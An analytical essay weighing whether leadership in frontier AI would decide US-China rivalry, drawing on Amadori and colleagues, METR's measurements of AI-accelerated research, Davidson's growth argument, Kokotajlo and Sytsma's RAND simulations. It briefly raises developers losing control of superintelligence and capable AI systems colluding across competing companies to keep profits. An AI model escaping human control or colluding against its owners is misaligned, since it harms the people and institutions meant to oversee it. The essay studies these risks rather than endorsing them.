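# Does control of frontier AI decide great-power competition, and does that make the future easier to forecast?

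## The claim and its parts

Great-power competition is the rivalry among the few states with enough military, economic and diplomatic strength to exert influence worldwide. In artificial intelligence, the two that matter most are the United States and China, which compete over frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Politicians have talked for years as if this contest would settle all the others. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, a remark that opens *AI geopolitics*, a 2026 article from the Milan business school SDA Bocconi. Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence", his preferred new name for frontier AI, simply wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objects that such language misdirects public concern and derails regulation.

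In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues claim that if AI progress is fast, access to AI capabilities will overwhelmingly determine geopolitical outcomes. Because one factor would matter so much, they expect scenarios of fast progress to be easier to forecast than most. Theirs is an unusually pure single-factor model, meaning a forecast or explanation that derives the outcome from one variable.

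The mechanism is automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of building better ones. At present, a country's progress in AI depends on several inputs, including researchers, money, energy and compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems). Amadori and colleagues argue that once AI takes over the key bottlenecks of research, one factor drives every strategically relevant capability: how good an actor's strongest AI is at AI research. In their account, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so the lead widens until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage.

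The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts depends on the circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require far more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from any existing or future attack.

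### What the model predicts

Amadori and colleagues assume that states fail to set up international arrangements that can prevent dangerous AI development. In this scenario, the superpowers race, with heavy state backing, towards superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field. The race ends in one of three ways. One state may achieve permanent global dominance. The developers may lose control of their AI, and humanity then dies out or permanently loses its say over the future. Or the states that are behind, seeing that they are about to lose, may attack the leader's AI program and start a war between major powers.

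Middle powers fare badly in this account. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea hold critical positions in the AI supply chain and could delay a superpower's program by withholding supplies, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to build domestic supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but any nuclear red line they drew around AI research would be unclear and leave no room for a measured response, so the deterrent would be unreliable. The remaining option, which the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, is to ally with one superpower and hope. The wager succeeds only if the patron reaches overwhelming capability first, keeps control of its AI and avoids war with its rivals. Even then, nothing obliges the winner to respect its ally's sovereignty.

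The converse prediction, which gets less attention, is that the future becomes harder to forecast if AI progress levels off before AI can automate its own research, because no single factor then dominates. Amadori and colleagues decline to forecast that case in detail and list risks instead. Weaker AI might still undermine mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Automation might concentrate power and cause unprecedented unemployment. Persuasive AI might manipulate whole populations, and democracies are especially vulnerable to this.

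The paper narrows the future of world politics to three outcomes: world domination by one state, human extinction or a great war. That is fewer than most people would list, which helps forecasters somewhat. But the three have very little in common, and access to AI does not determine which one occurs. According to the paper, whether the laggards attack depends on how predictable AI progress turns out to be and how well the leader hides its program. Whether the leader keeps control of its systems is a separate question, and partly a technical one. The paper also starts from an assumption about whether states will agree to restrain AI development, which is an ordinary diplomatic question of the kind that the single factor was supposed to let forecasters skip.

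In this model, the easier AI progress is to predict, the sooner the lagging powers see defeat coming and the more likely they are to strike. The players' foresight therefore changes the outcome that an outside forecaster is trying to predict.

### Four claims in one

The argument bundles together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. AI outweighs other sources of power. Given fast progress, having the best AI counts for more than population, territory, industry, alliances or nuclear weapons.
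2. The leader's advantage grows. Being ahead in AI helps a state pull further ahead, so that rivals cannot catch up by copying, spending or waiting.
3. The advantage converts into control over rivals. Other states end up doing what the leader wants, or lose the ability to refuse.
4. Dominance by one factor makes outcomes forecastable.

Any one of these parts can be false while the others are true. AI could be the most important resource a state can own, yet control of it could pass from one state to another every few months. Or one state's lead could widen for decades while the state that is behind keeps enough nuclear weapons to ignore the leading state's demands.

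The fourth claim is about what people can know, whereas the others are about what causes what. Suppose a village plans an outdoor fair for a Saturday three months away, and whether it goes ahead depends almost entirely on rain. A single-factor model of the fair is therefore correct, but nobody can say today whether the fair will happen, because nobody knows whether it will rain. The manager of the local supermarket can probably predict that day's milk sales to within a few crates, even though they depend on hundreds of separate decisions, none of which matters much.

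Amadori and colleagues could reasonably reply that knowing the decisive factor makes conditional forecasts easy. Organisers who know that rain is decisive for their fair can predict that there will be no fair if it rains, and they know which forecast to watch. Amadori and colleagues also claim only that fast-progress scenarios are more tractable than most, not that they are easy. But forecasting what will actually happen in world politics still requires working out who will lead in AI, when and by how much, and then what the leader will choose to do. The Vassal's Wager leaves that last question open.

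A long-standing distinction in international relations complicates the claim about control over rivals. Scholars separate a state's power resources, such as soldiers, factories, money, and now compute and AI models, from its influence, meaning what it gets others to do. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979, online since 2011), the political scientist David Baldwin criticised a tendency to exaggerate how readily a power resource suited to one purpose serves another. He wanted any statement about power to specify who influences whom, and about what. Predictions that ignore this fail often enough that Baldwin proposed a label for the pattern, "the paradox of unrealized power", in which supposedly weak states defeat or sway strong ones. An advantage in finding software flaws, for example, gives a state leverage over an enemy with vulnerable networks, but it is much less clear that the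 same advantage would get a neighbour to sign a trade treaty.

International relations scholars call the present order anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could turn that anarchy into a hierarchy. A state with complete world domination would have influence over everyone about everything, so the caution about the gap between resources and influence would no longer apply. But this is true by definition, because assuming a decisive strategic advantage already assumes that resources have been converted into influence. It still has to be shown that a lead in AI, even a large one, would produce such an advantage.

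### Inventing, controlling, having access and using

"Access to AI" is ambiguous because a state can be related to a frontier system in at least four ways. Its firms may have invented the system. Its government may control it, meaning the government decides who gets it and for what. Its citizens and ministries may have access to it, often by renting it from abroad. And they may use it in ways that change how an army fights or a factory runs.

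Those who build, control and use a frontier AI system are often different parties. In the United States, private companies do most of the inventing. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal 2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The firms therefore understand the technology better than their regulators do, and Segal treats them as geopolitical actors. The government can still impose control abruptly. In June 2026, according to SDA Bocconi, it blocked Fable 5, a model built by the private company Anthropic. A government also seems able to use a system without having settled who controls it. Months before the block, the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons and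 had designated the company a supply chain risk, while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

For most countries, the main question is access to AI. In *The Great AI Game* (2026), the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) accepts that frontier models, compute and talent are decisive in the struggle for global supremacy, but argues that every other state can get strategically sufficient AI without developing its own frontier models. The institute adds that this holds as long as openly available models keep catching up with frontier models within months.

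The use of a technology lags behind access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that almost a year after "thinking" models (which reason at length before they answer) arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Releasing a technology does not complete its diffusion, which is its spread between countries and through the firms and institutions within each country.

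Amadori and colleagues shift between two of these relations. Their short statement of the claim is about access to AI capabilities, but the mechanism behind it depends on the research ability of an actor's own strongest AI. A country that rents a frontier model has access to AI capabilities but does not have a frontier AI of its own to do the research. The mechanism requires an actor to control an AI system and use it to develop its successor.

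### AI as a normal technology

The main opposing view also comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many sectors of the economy, as electricity did, and they expect its effects to be profound. In their view, those effects arrive as people and institutions adopt the technology and reorganise around it, which takes decades and gives societies many chances to shape the result.

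In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan illustrated the sequence with software engineering. Models improve quickly, and companies turn them into products such as coding agents. Programmers then learn by trial and error how to work with those products. Finally, the industry itself restructures, which Narayanan thinks has hardly begun even in software, one of the earliest fields to adopt AI. If this is right, the country with the best model may gain less than the country that reorganises first.

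Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they think its social effects are harder to forecast than its technical development. In their view, those effects emerge from the way people and technology interact, so they cannot be predicted from the logic of the technology alone. This contradicts the idea that a forecaster who knows the state of AI can infer the state of the world. It is consistent with Amadori and colleagues' converse prediction that the future is hard to foresee when AI has not automated its own research.

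The two camps disagree about what such automation would do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. But they doubt that even this would lead to superintelligence, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, and a better design cannot remove them. In September 2026 Narayanan applied this point to Anthropic's figures on how much of the company's development work AI was doing. None of that work had yet reached the highest level of automation, but he would not expect a sudden break even if AI took over every task that people can specify. In his view, human work would move into the gaps between tasks, which are essential but hard to formalise. People would therefore remain the bottleneck, whereas the single-factor model requires that bottleneck to disappear.

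## Why a lead in AI might grow instead of shrink

Technological leads usually shrink, because copying an invention takes less effort than making it. Some people expect AI to be an exception, either because a better AI may help researchers build a still better one, or because AI may let a whole economy grow faster the larger it gets. In both cases, the lead widens only if growth keeps accelerating.

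### When AI does the research

Amadori and colleagues rely on a feedback loop in which whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest. A laboratory could use thousands of copies of its AI as research staff and finish its next model sooner. That model would do even more of the research, so the one after it would arrive sooner still. A rival with weaker AI would go through the same steps more slowly.

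The loop does not guarantee a widening gap. Let A be the research labour that a laboratory's AI supplies, counted in human researchers, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = cAᵖ

where c is a constant and p measures the strength of the feedback. If p is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, and a laboratory with twice its rival's A will always have twice as much. If p is greater than 1, the laboratory that is ahead also has the higher percentage growth rate, so the ratio between the two keeps rising. If p is less than 1, the ratio drifts back towards 1, even though AI is doing all the research in both places.

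Diminishing returns lower p, because researchers find the easy improvements first. A shortage of compute also lowers it, because experiments need chips, and a million AI researchers sharing one data centre would spend most of their time waiting for results.

### What the laboratories have measured

Most of what outsiders know about the strength of this loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes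 about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses that this number is very uncertain. METR also warns that its measure of progress covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger.

Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats those answers as very weak evidence. People seem to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings that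 people overestimate them.

Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. Someone who becomes 12 times as fast at half of a job, and no faster at the other half, finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. The slow half then takes nearly all the working day, so making the AI better at the fast half saves little more time.

OpenAI has automated some parts of its research much more than others. *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step programming work) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs finished models. As of August, agents seldom did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's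 *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, a researcher who would give up at most 40% of the staff believes the agents make the team about 1.7 times as productive. The companies and questions differ, but this estimate is much closer to METR's doubling than to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

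There is less evidence about what could limit progress. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis most to judge whether p is above or below 1.

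The speed-up is strong evidence that AI now helps to build AI, but much weaker evidence that a leader will pull away. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a trend in Anthropic's test scores that suddenly became about twice as steep around October 2025. If p is above 1, the trend should keep getting steeper, but one year of scores is too little to show whether the slope changed once or is still increasing. METR does see a significant risk of further acceleration. But other companies are also automating their research, and if Anthropic's closest rivals speed up just as much, none of them will gain on the others.

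Some evidence suggests that a lead in AI could grow. Anthropic has three internal models that are better than anything it has released, so its rivals cannot rent the AI that does its research. Using AI in research is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A laboratory with fewer chips could not run that much AI even if it stole an identical model.

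Anthropic's secrecy about the report is evidence against a growing lead. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation for the redactions, which is that details of what drives the speed-up could serve others as a roadmap. If a written description is enough to speed up competitors, part of Anthropic's lead consists of ideas that are easy to copy, and that part will last only as long as the company can keep them secret.

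### Davidson's growth argument

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the same kind of feedback could work for a whole country. If it could, the leader in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

National economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays the same. Davidson expects growth rates to rise over time with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that automates both mental and physical work. A country today can invest its output in machines, but it cannot manufacture workers. With AGI it could, and the extra workers would produce more output, which would pay for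 more workers. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

He illustrates such faster-than-exponential growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. This is the earlier formula with p = 2, because the percentage growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Take k = 0.01, measure time in years, and give the leader a starting output of 2 and the follower 1:

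| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 2 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 2 |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe the period before growth meets some physical limit. The follower reaches an output of 2 in year 50, which is where the leader began. It is still 50 years behind, as it was at the start, but a 50-year lag now means a far larger gap in output.

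This would matter even if growth never became infinite. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50% larger than the follower's, which at 3% annual growth puts it about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same growth path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as the follower's.

The equation also shows that a single factor can decide who wins without making the size of the lead easy to forecast. If k is a tenth higher, at 0.011, the leader's output in year 45 is 200 instead of 20, but the point of infinite output only moves from year 50 to about halfway through year 45. A forecaster with a small error in k would therefore be right about who wins and only a few years off about when, but could be wildly wrong about how far ahead the leader is in a given year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*,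 Mowshowitz similarly argues that small differences in how fast AI progress accelerates can greatly change when or how things happen.

### Four objections and Davidson's replies

The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade. If the United States has 25% of world output and the other countries trade freely among themselves, they form the larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. But Britain still produced only 8% of world output at the end, so its rise is not a precedent for one country producing half.

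Davidson adds that the United States and its allies (the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) already produce more than half of world output, about 50.5% by his rough figures. If Canada alone left, the bloc would fall below half.

A second difficulty is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to reinvent those machines. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could accept the damage. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader's share would not change, and its output would soon recover in a world where output doubles every year or even every week. Separating gradually would do less damage, and the threat of ending trade might be enough to win the leader favourable terms.

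That reply assumes equal damage on both sides. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and a break cuts its production to a third, while the rest of the world, which includes ASML, loses only half of its own. The two sides then produce the same amount, and the leader has given up its majority.

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that followers can copy what others have invented. Japan and China grew faster than the United States this way for much of the late twentieth century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early "thinking" model, made similar systems much easier to reproduce just by including a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also train their own models on its answers, and anyone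 who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

To stop all this, the American government would have to bar its companies from many profitable sales. That would make the country poorer in the short run in exchange for a larger share of world output later. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do so, and notes that shutting out other democracies would offend many Americans' values. He can imagine the attempt coming from a small faction that has seized power in a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government, or from a bloc of the United States and its allies that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries. The bloc would extend the existing export controls on AI chips.

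The last objection is that forming one bloc sets a precedent for forming another within it. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody form a bloc at all. Davidson offers several ways around the problem and finds two especially compelling. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

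Overall, he thinks the leading AI country, meaning the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, and expects a lot of diffusion by default. Mental labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labour, most of which are outside the United States. So American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. A German manufacturer might follow an American AI's instructions for building robots in its existing factory. If several AI companies wanted its business, the manufacturer could keep much of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. An American ban on such sales would cost the AI companies most of their foreign revenue, and their customers might buy from China instead.

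Davidson also describes a way to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so almost all of it can be captured only in space. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources, and it would keep them after technology had reached its limits and other countries had caught up. This would preserve an existing imbalance, but it would create a new one only if the race for space resources were itself winner-takes-all, which Davidson leaves open.

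### How fast followers can copy

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in 2019 that a decisive lead was possible even if AI progressed gradually. He assumed a transition like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Since industrialisation began, he thought, a technological lead of 30 years had probably been enough to defeat everyone else. At 10 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be three years, and at 100 times, about four months. Technology companies often have leads that long, and they could keep their ideas secret for a few years much more easily than Britain could hide an industrial economy for decades.

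In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo retracted a key step in his earlier argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project hoards its discoveries, the leader's stock of extra ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same, as the 50-year lead does in the worked example. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind.

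If 90% of the leading project's new ideas come from public research, the same discoveries also help its rival, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

He still defends part of the argument. He thinks a short lead would be enough if a project could keep it, and that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of the transition would probably gain a decisive advantage. On this view, the leader's prospects depend on how much of the world's progress it makes itself and keeps to itself.

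Critics of Davidson's essay doubt that followers could copy in time. If superhuman AI made a country's progress 100 times faster, its rivals' engineers would still need months to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because once AI had replaced human researchers, few people would know any secrets. Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, either their own or rented, and that copying a finished product should always be easier than inventing it. The two sides mostly disagree about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson accepts that in a very rapid burst of progress, six-month-old AI might be nearly useless for catching up. But he expects the burst to end eventually, and followers would then soon have AI about as good as the leader's.

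Another criticism is that the German robots, if they were highly capable AI systems, might coordinate with each other to keep the profits, even if they belonged to competing companies. European traders and colonisers competed fiercely too, yet the people whose land and labour they used seldom got most of the gains. Davidson concedes that the comparison is chilling but points out that the German government could tax production on its own soil.

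If followers eventually get equally good AI, the leader has to build a dominant physical economy before they do. Davidson considers a company that owns $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, and has nine months before its rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company's stock would have to double every month to overtake it, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson would bet against that happening immediately after AGI, when he expects a doubling to take about a year. He has since come to think it more plausible, because the company could start building after a burst of software progress, when its AI would be much stronger.

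## A mathematical model of when an AI lead becomes permanent

In Davidson's growth equation, the leader and the follower don't affect each other, so he considers copying only as an objection to his argument. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research nonprofit RAND, puts copying and self-reinforcing growth into the same equations to see which is stronger.

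Sytsma distinguishes a first-mover lead from a decisive economic advantage. A first-mover lead is a temporary head start in AI capability, deployment or hardware. A decisive economic advantage is a regime in which feedback widens the leader's economic lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. A large head start may fade, and a small one may grow for decades. The new term echoes Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", but Sytsma applies it only to income and leaves open whether a richer bloc could make a poorer one obey.

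### The three gaps

The model follows three gaps between two blocs, which could also be single countries. The technology gap, x, compares how much a unit of labour, human or AI, produces in each bloc. The deployment gap, z, compares how much AI labour each economy uses. The hardware gap, h, compares the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 therefore means parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The gaps change at these rates:

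dx/dt = φ + ax + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + bz − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + ch

Here y is the income gap. Sytsma writes a, b and c as λ with subscripts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Head start: how fast outside causes widen the technology, deployment and hardware gaps, for a limited time | 0 to 1 |
| a | Technology feedback: how a technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
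| b | Deployment feedback: the same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| c | Hardware feedback: the same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning by doing: how much wider deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Reinvestment: how much an income gap widens the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 |

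If a self-feedback is negative, a gap closes unless something else sustains it, because followers copy technology, the leader's market for AI fills up, and other countries eventually build their own chip factories. If a is −0.14, a technology gap halves in about five years. If a is positive, better AI helps to build better AI faster than the follower can copy it. The term min(z, h) means that a bloc learns only from AI that it runs, so wanting to deploy more than its hardware allows does not add to its learning.

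The income gap is

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

where k is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investment responds quickly, capital grows in step with productivity, so k equals x + z and the formula shrinks to y = x + z. Adding logarithms multiplies ratios. A leader with twice the technology quality and three times the effective labour therefore has six times the income. If investment is slow, its income is at first only about 3.5 times the follower's and rises towards six as capital builds up.

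### When a lead dies out

Suppose that the head start is over, so that φ, ξ and ψ are zero, and that hardware is plentiful. The hardware equation then has no influence on the other two, which become

dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + bz

To find out whether the gaps grow or shrink, look for a solution in which both change at the same percentage rate g. Then gx = ax + βz and gz = ρx + bz. Moving the self-feedback terms to the left and multiplying the two equations together gives

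(g − a)(g − b) = βρ

or, written out, g² − (a + b)g + (ab − βρ) = 0. This quadratic has two solutions, which add up to a + b and whose product is ab − βρ. A lead dies out from any starting point only if both solutions are negative, which requires a negative sum and a positive product:

a + b < 0 and ab > βρ

If a and b are both negative, ab measures how quickly the two gaps shrink on their own, and βρ measures how strongly each gap widens the other. Deployment produces data and experience that improve the technology, and people find more uses for better technology. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It can make a lead grow even though each gap would shrink on its own.

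Neither condition depends on the size of the initial lead, so a longer head start can make dominance arrive sooner but cannot turn a fading lead into a growing one. A positive a, by contrast, always makes the lead grow, because b is negative throughout Sytsma's range, which makes ab negative.

One of his illustrations is a world in which AI progress stalls, with both self-feedbacks at −0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1. The self-feedbacks sum to −0.5, and their product, 0.0625, exceeds βρ, which is 0.005. The two solutions for g are about −0.18 and −0.32. The slower one determines how long the lead lasts, and gives it a half-life of 3.9 years. A leader that starts with twice the follower's income would have about 1.4 times as much as the follower after four years and 1.2 times as much after eight.

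In his flywheel illustration, both self-feedbacks are −0.2, but β and ρ are each 0.9. Left alone, the gaps would close a little faster than in most of his other examples, but βρ is 0.81 and ab is only 0.04, so the gaps widen. The larger solution for g is 0.7, which means the gap doubles about once a year while hardware is not scarce. Because the gap is a logarithm, each doubling squares the underlying ratio, so a twofold lead would become fourfold after one year, 16-fold after two and 256-fold after three. No two economies have ever diverged nearly that fast, and even in the model, hardware would run short first.

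### How scarce hardware can protect a lead

Hardware is scarce when the leader wants to deploy more AI than it can run. More ambition then brings no more learning, which breaks the flywheel. But a richer bloc can buy more chips and power stations. Its extra income pays for hardware, the hardware lets it run more AI, it learns from running that AI, and the better technology raises its income again. If investment is fast, the income gap is now x + h, and the equations for technology and hardware become

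dx/dt = ax + βh

dh/dt = μx + (c + μ)h

The conditions have the same form as before, so the lead fades only if a + c + μ < 0 and a(c + μ) > βμ. In the flywheel illustration, c is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, so a(c + μ) is 0.02 and βμ is 0.09. The second condition fails and the lead keeps growing, but it now takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. Sytsma calls scarce hardware a moat in such cases, because the follower has less income to spend on escaping the same shortage.

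Whether the lead lasts depends heavily on how much the leader reinvests. With the other values unchanged, the lead would fade if μ were below about 0.036. Sytsma matches μ to the share of national income that goes into AI infrastructure each year, from 0.3% for business as usual to 10% for something like a wartime mobilisation, so the threshold is about 3.6% of income. For comparison, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 ran at about 0.4% of world output.

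### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody has measured most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew each one at random from its range, independently of the others and with every value equally likely. He ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run, and divided the runs equally among head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow investment.

The lead faded in 21% of the runs. In 51%, the leader's income (output per person) reached at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. Starting from parity, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades to open such a gap. A country with a quarter of its rival's population and 100 times its income would have an economy 25 times as large.

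The share of leads that faded stayed between 20% and 24% for every length of head start, as expected from the stability conditions. The share of 100-fold gaps varied much more, from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment.

In the remaining 28% of runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold. Sytsma gives the average income ratio in this group as 1.3. That cannot be an ordinary mean, because he also finds that lowering the threshold to 50-fold would add about one percentage point to the share of runs that pass it, and those runs alone would pull the mean above 2. Whatever kind of average it is, many of these leads are "divergent" only in the mathematical sense that the gap is still growing, since a bloc that is 30% richer after 20 years has not escaped its rival.

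Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology, meaning *a* was positive. The hardware loop produced 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel alone produced only two, because leads that start with the flywheel usually run into a hardware shortage. Sytsma's shorter account for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives median times to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 without it.

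### What a follower could do

Sytsma restarted each of these runs from the moment the leader first became five times as rich, this time letting the follower intervene. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's advanced chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research, its learning from deployment and its investment in hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar barriers to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

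| Intervention | 100-fold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Average delay otherwise | 100-fold gap avoided, no self-reinforcement | Average delay otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
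| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

The difference is large, but the figures without self-reinforcement come from only about 80 runs. The bar for success is also low, since a run meets it even if the leader ends up 90 times as rich.

Denial works so poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma made the intervention small. Even the strong version lowers a by only 0.06, while the positive half of the range extends to 0.5. If a is spread evenly over that half, the policy would turn only 12% of its values negative. Lowering a by 0.25 would turn half of them negative. So the table shows that stopping self-reinforcing technology would require slowing the research itself by a lot, not that it would be impossible.

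Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if it begins early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because moving from weak to strong denial at the same late moment triples the success rate, and Sytsma says the results of strong denial vary little across the early starting points.

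It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would carry out such a policy. Governments usually impose export controls on rivals that depend on their exports. A follower could do the same if it controlled something the leader could not replace, such as ASML's machines. Otherwise it might have to use sabotage or force, which the model does not include.

### How the chosen ranges shape the results

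The figure of 96% seems to show that self-reinforcing technology is nearly always behind economic dominance. But Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is above zero. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore had self-reinforcing technology by construction, and in every one of them the lead had to grow. Combining these expected numbers with the reported totals gives a more useful breakdown:

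| Technology feedback | Expected runs | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2,500 | 0 | about 560 | 1,942 |
| Negative | 1,500 | about 840 | about 570 | 82 |

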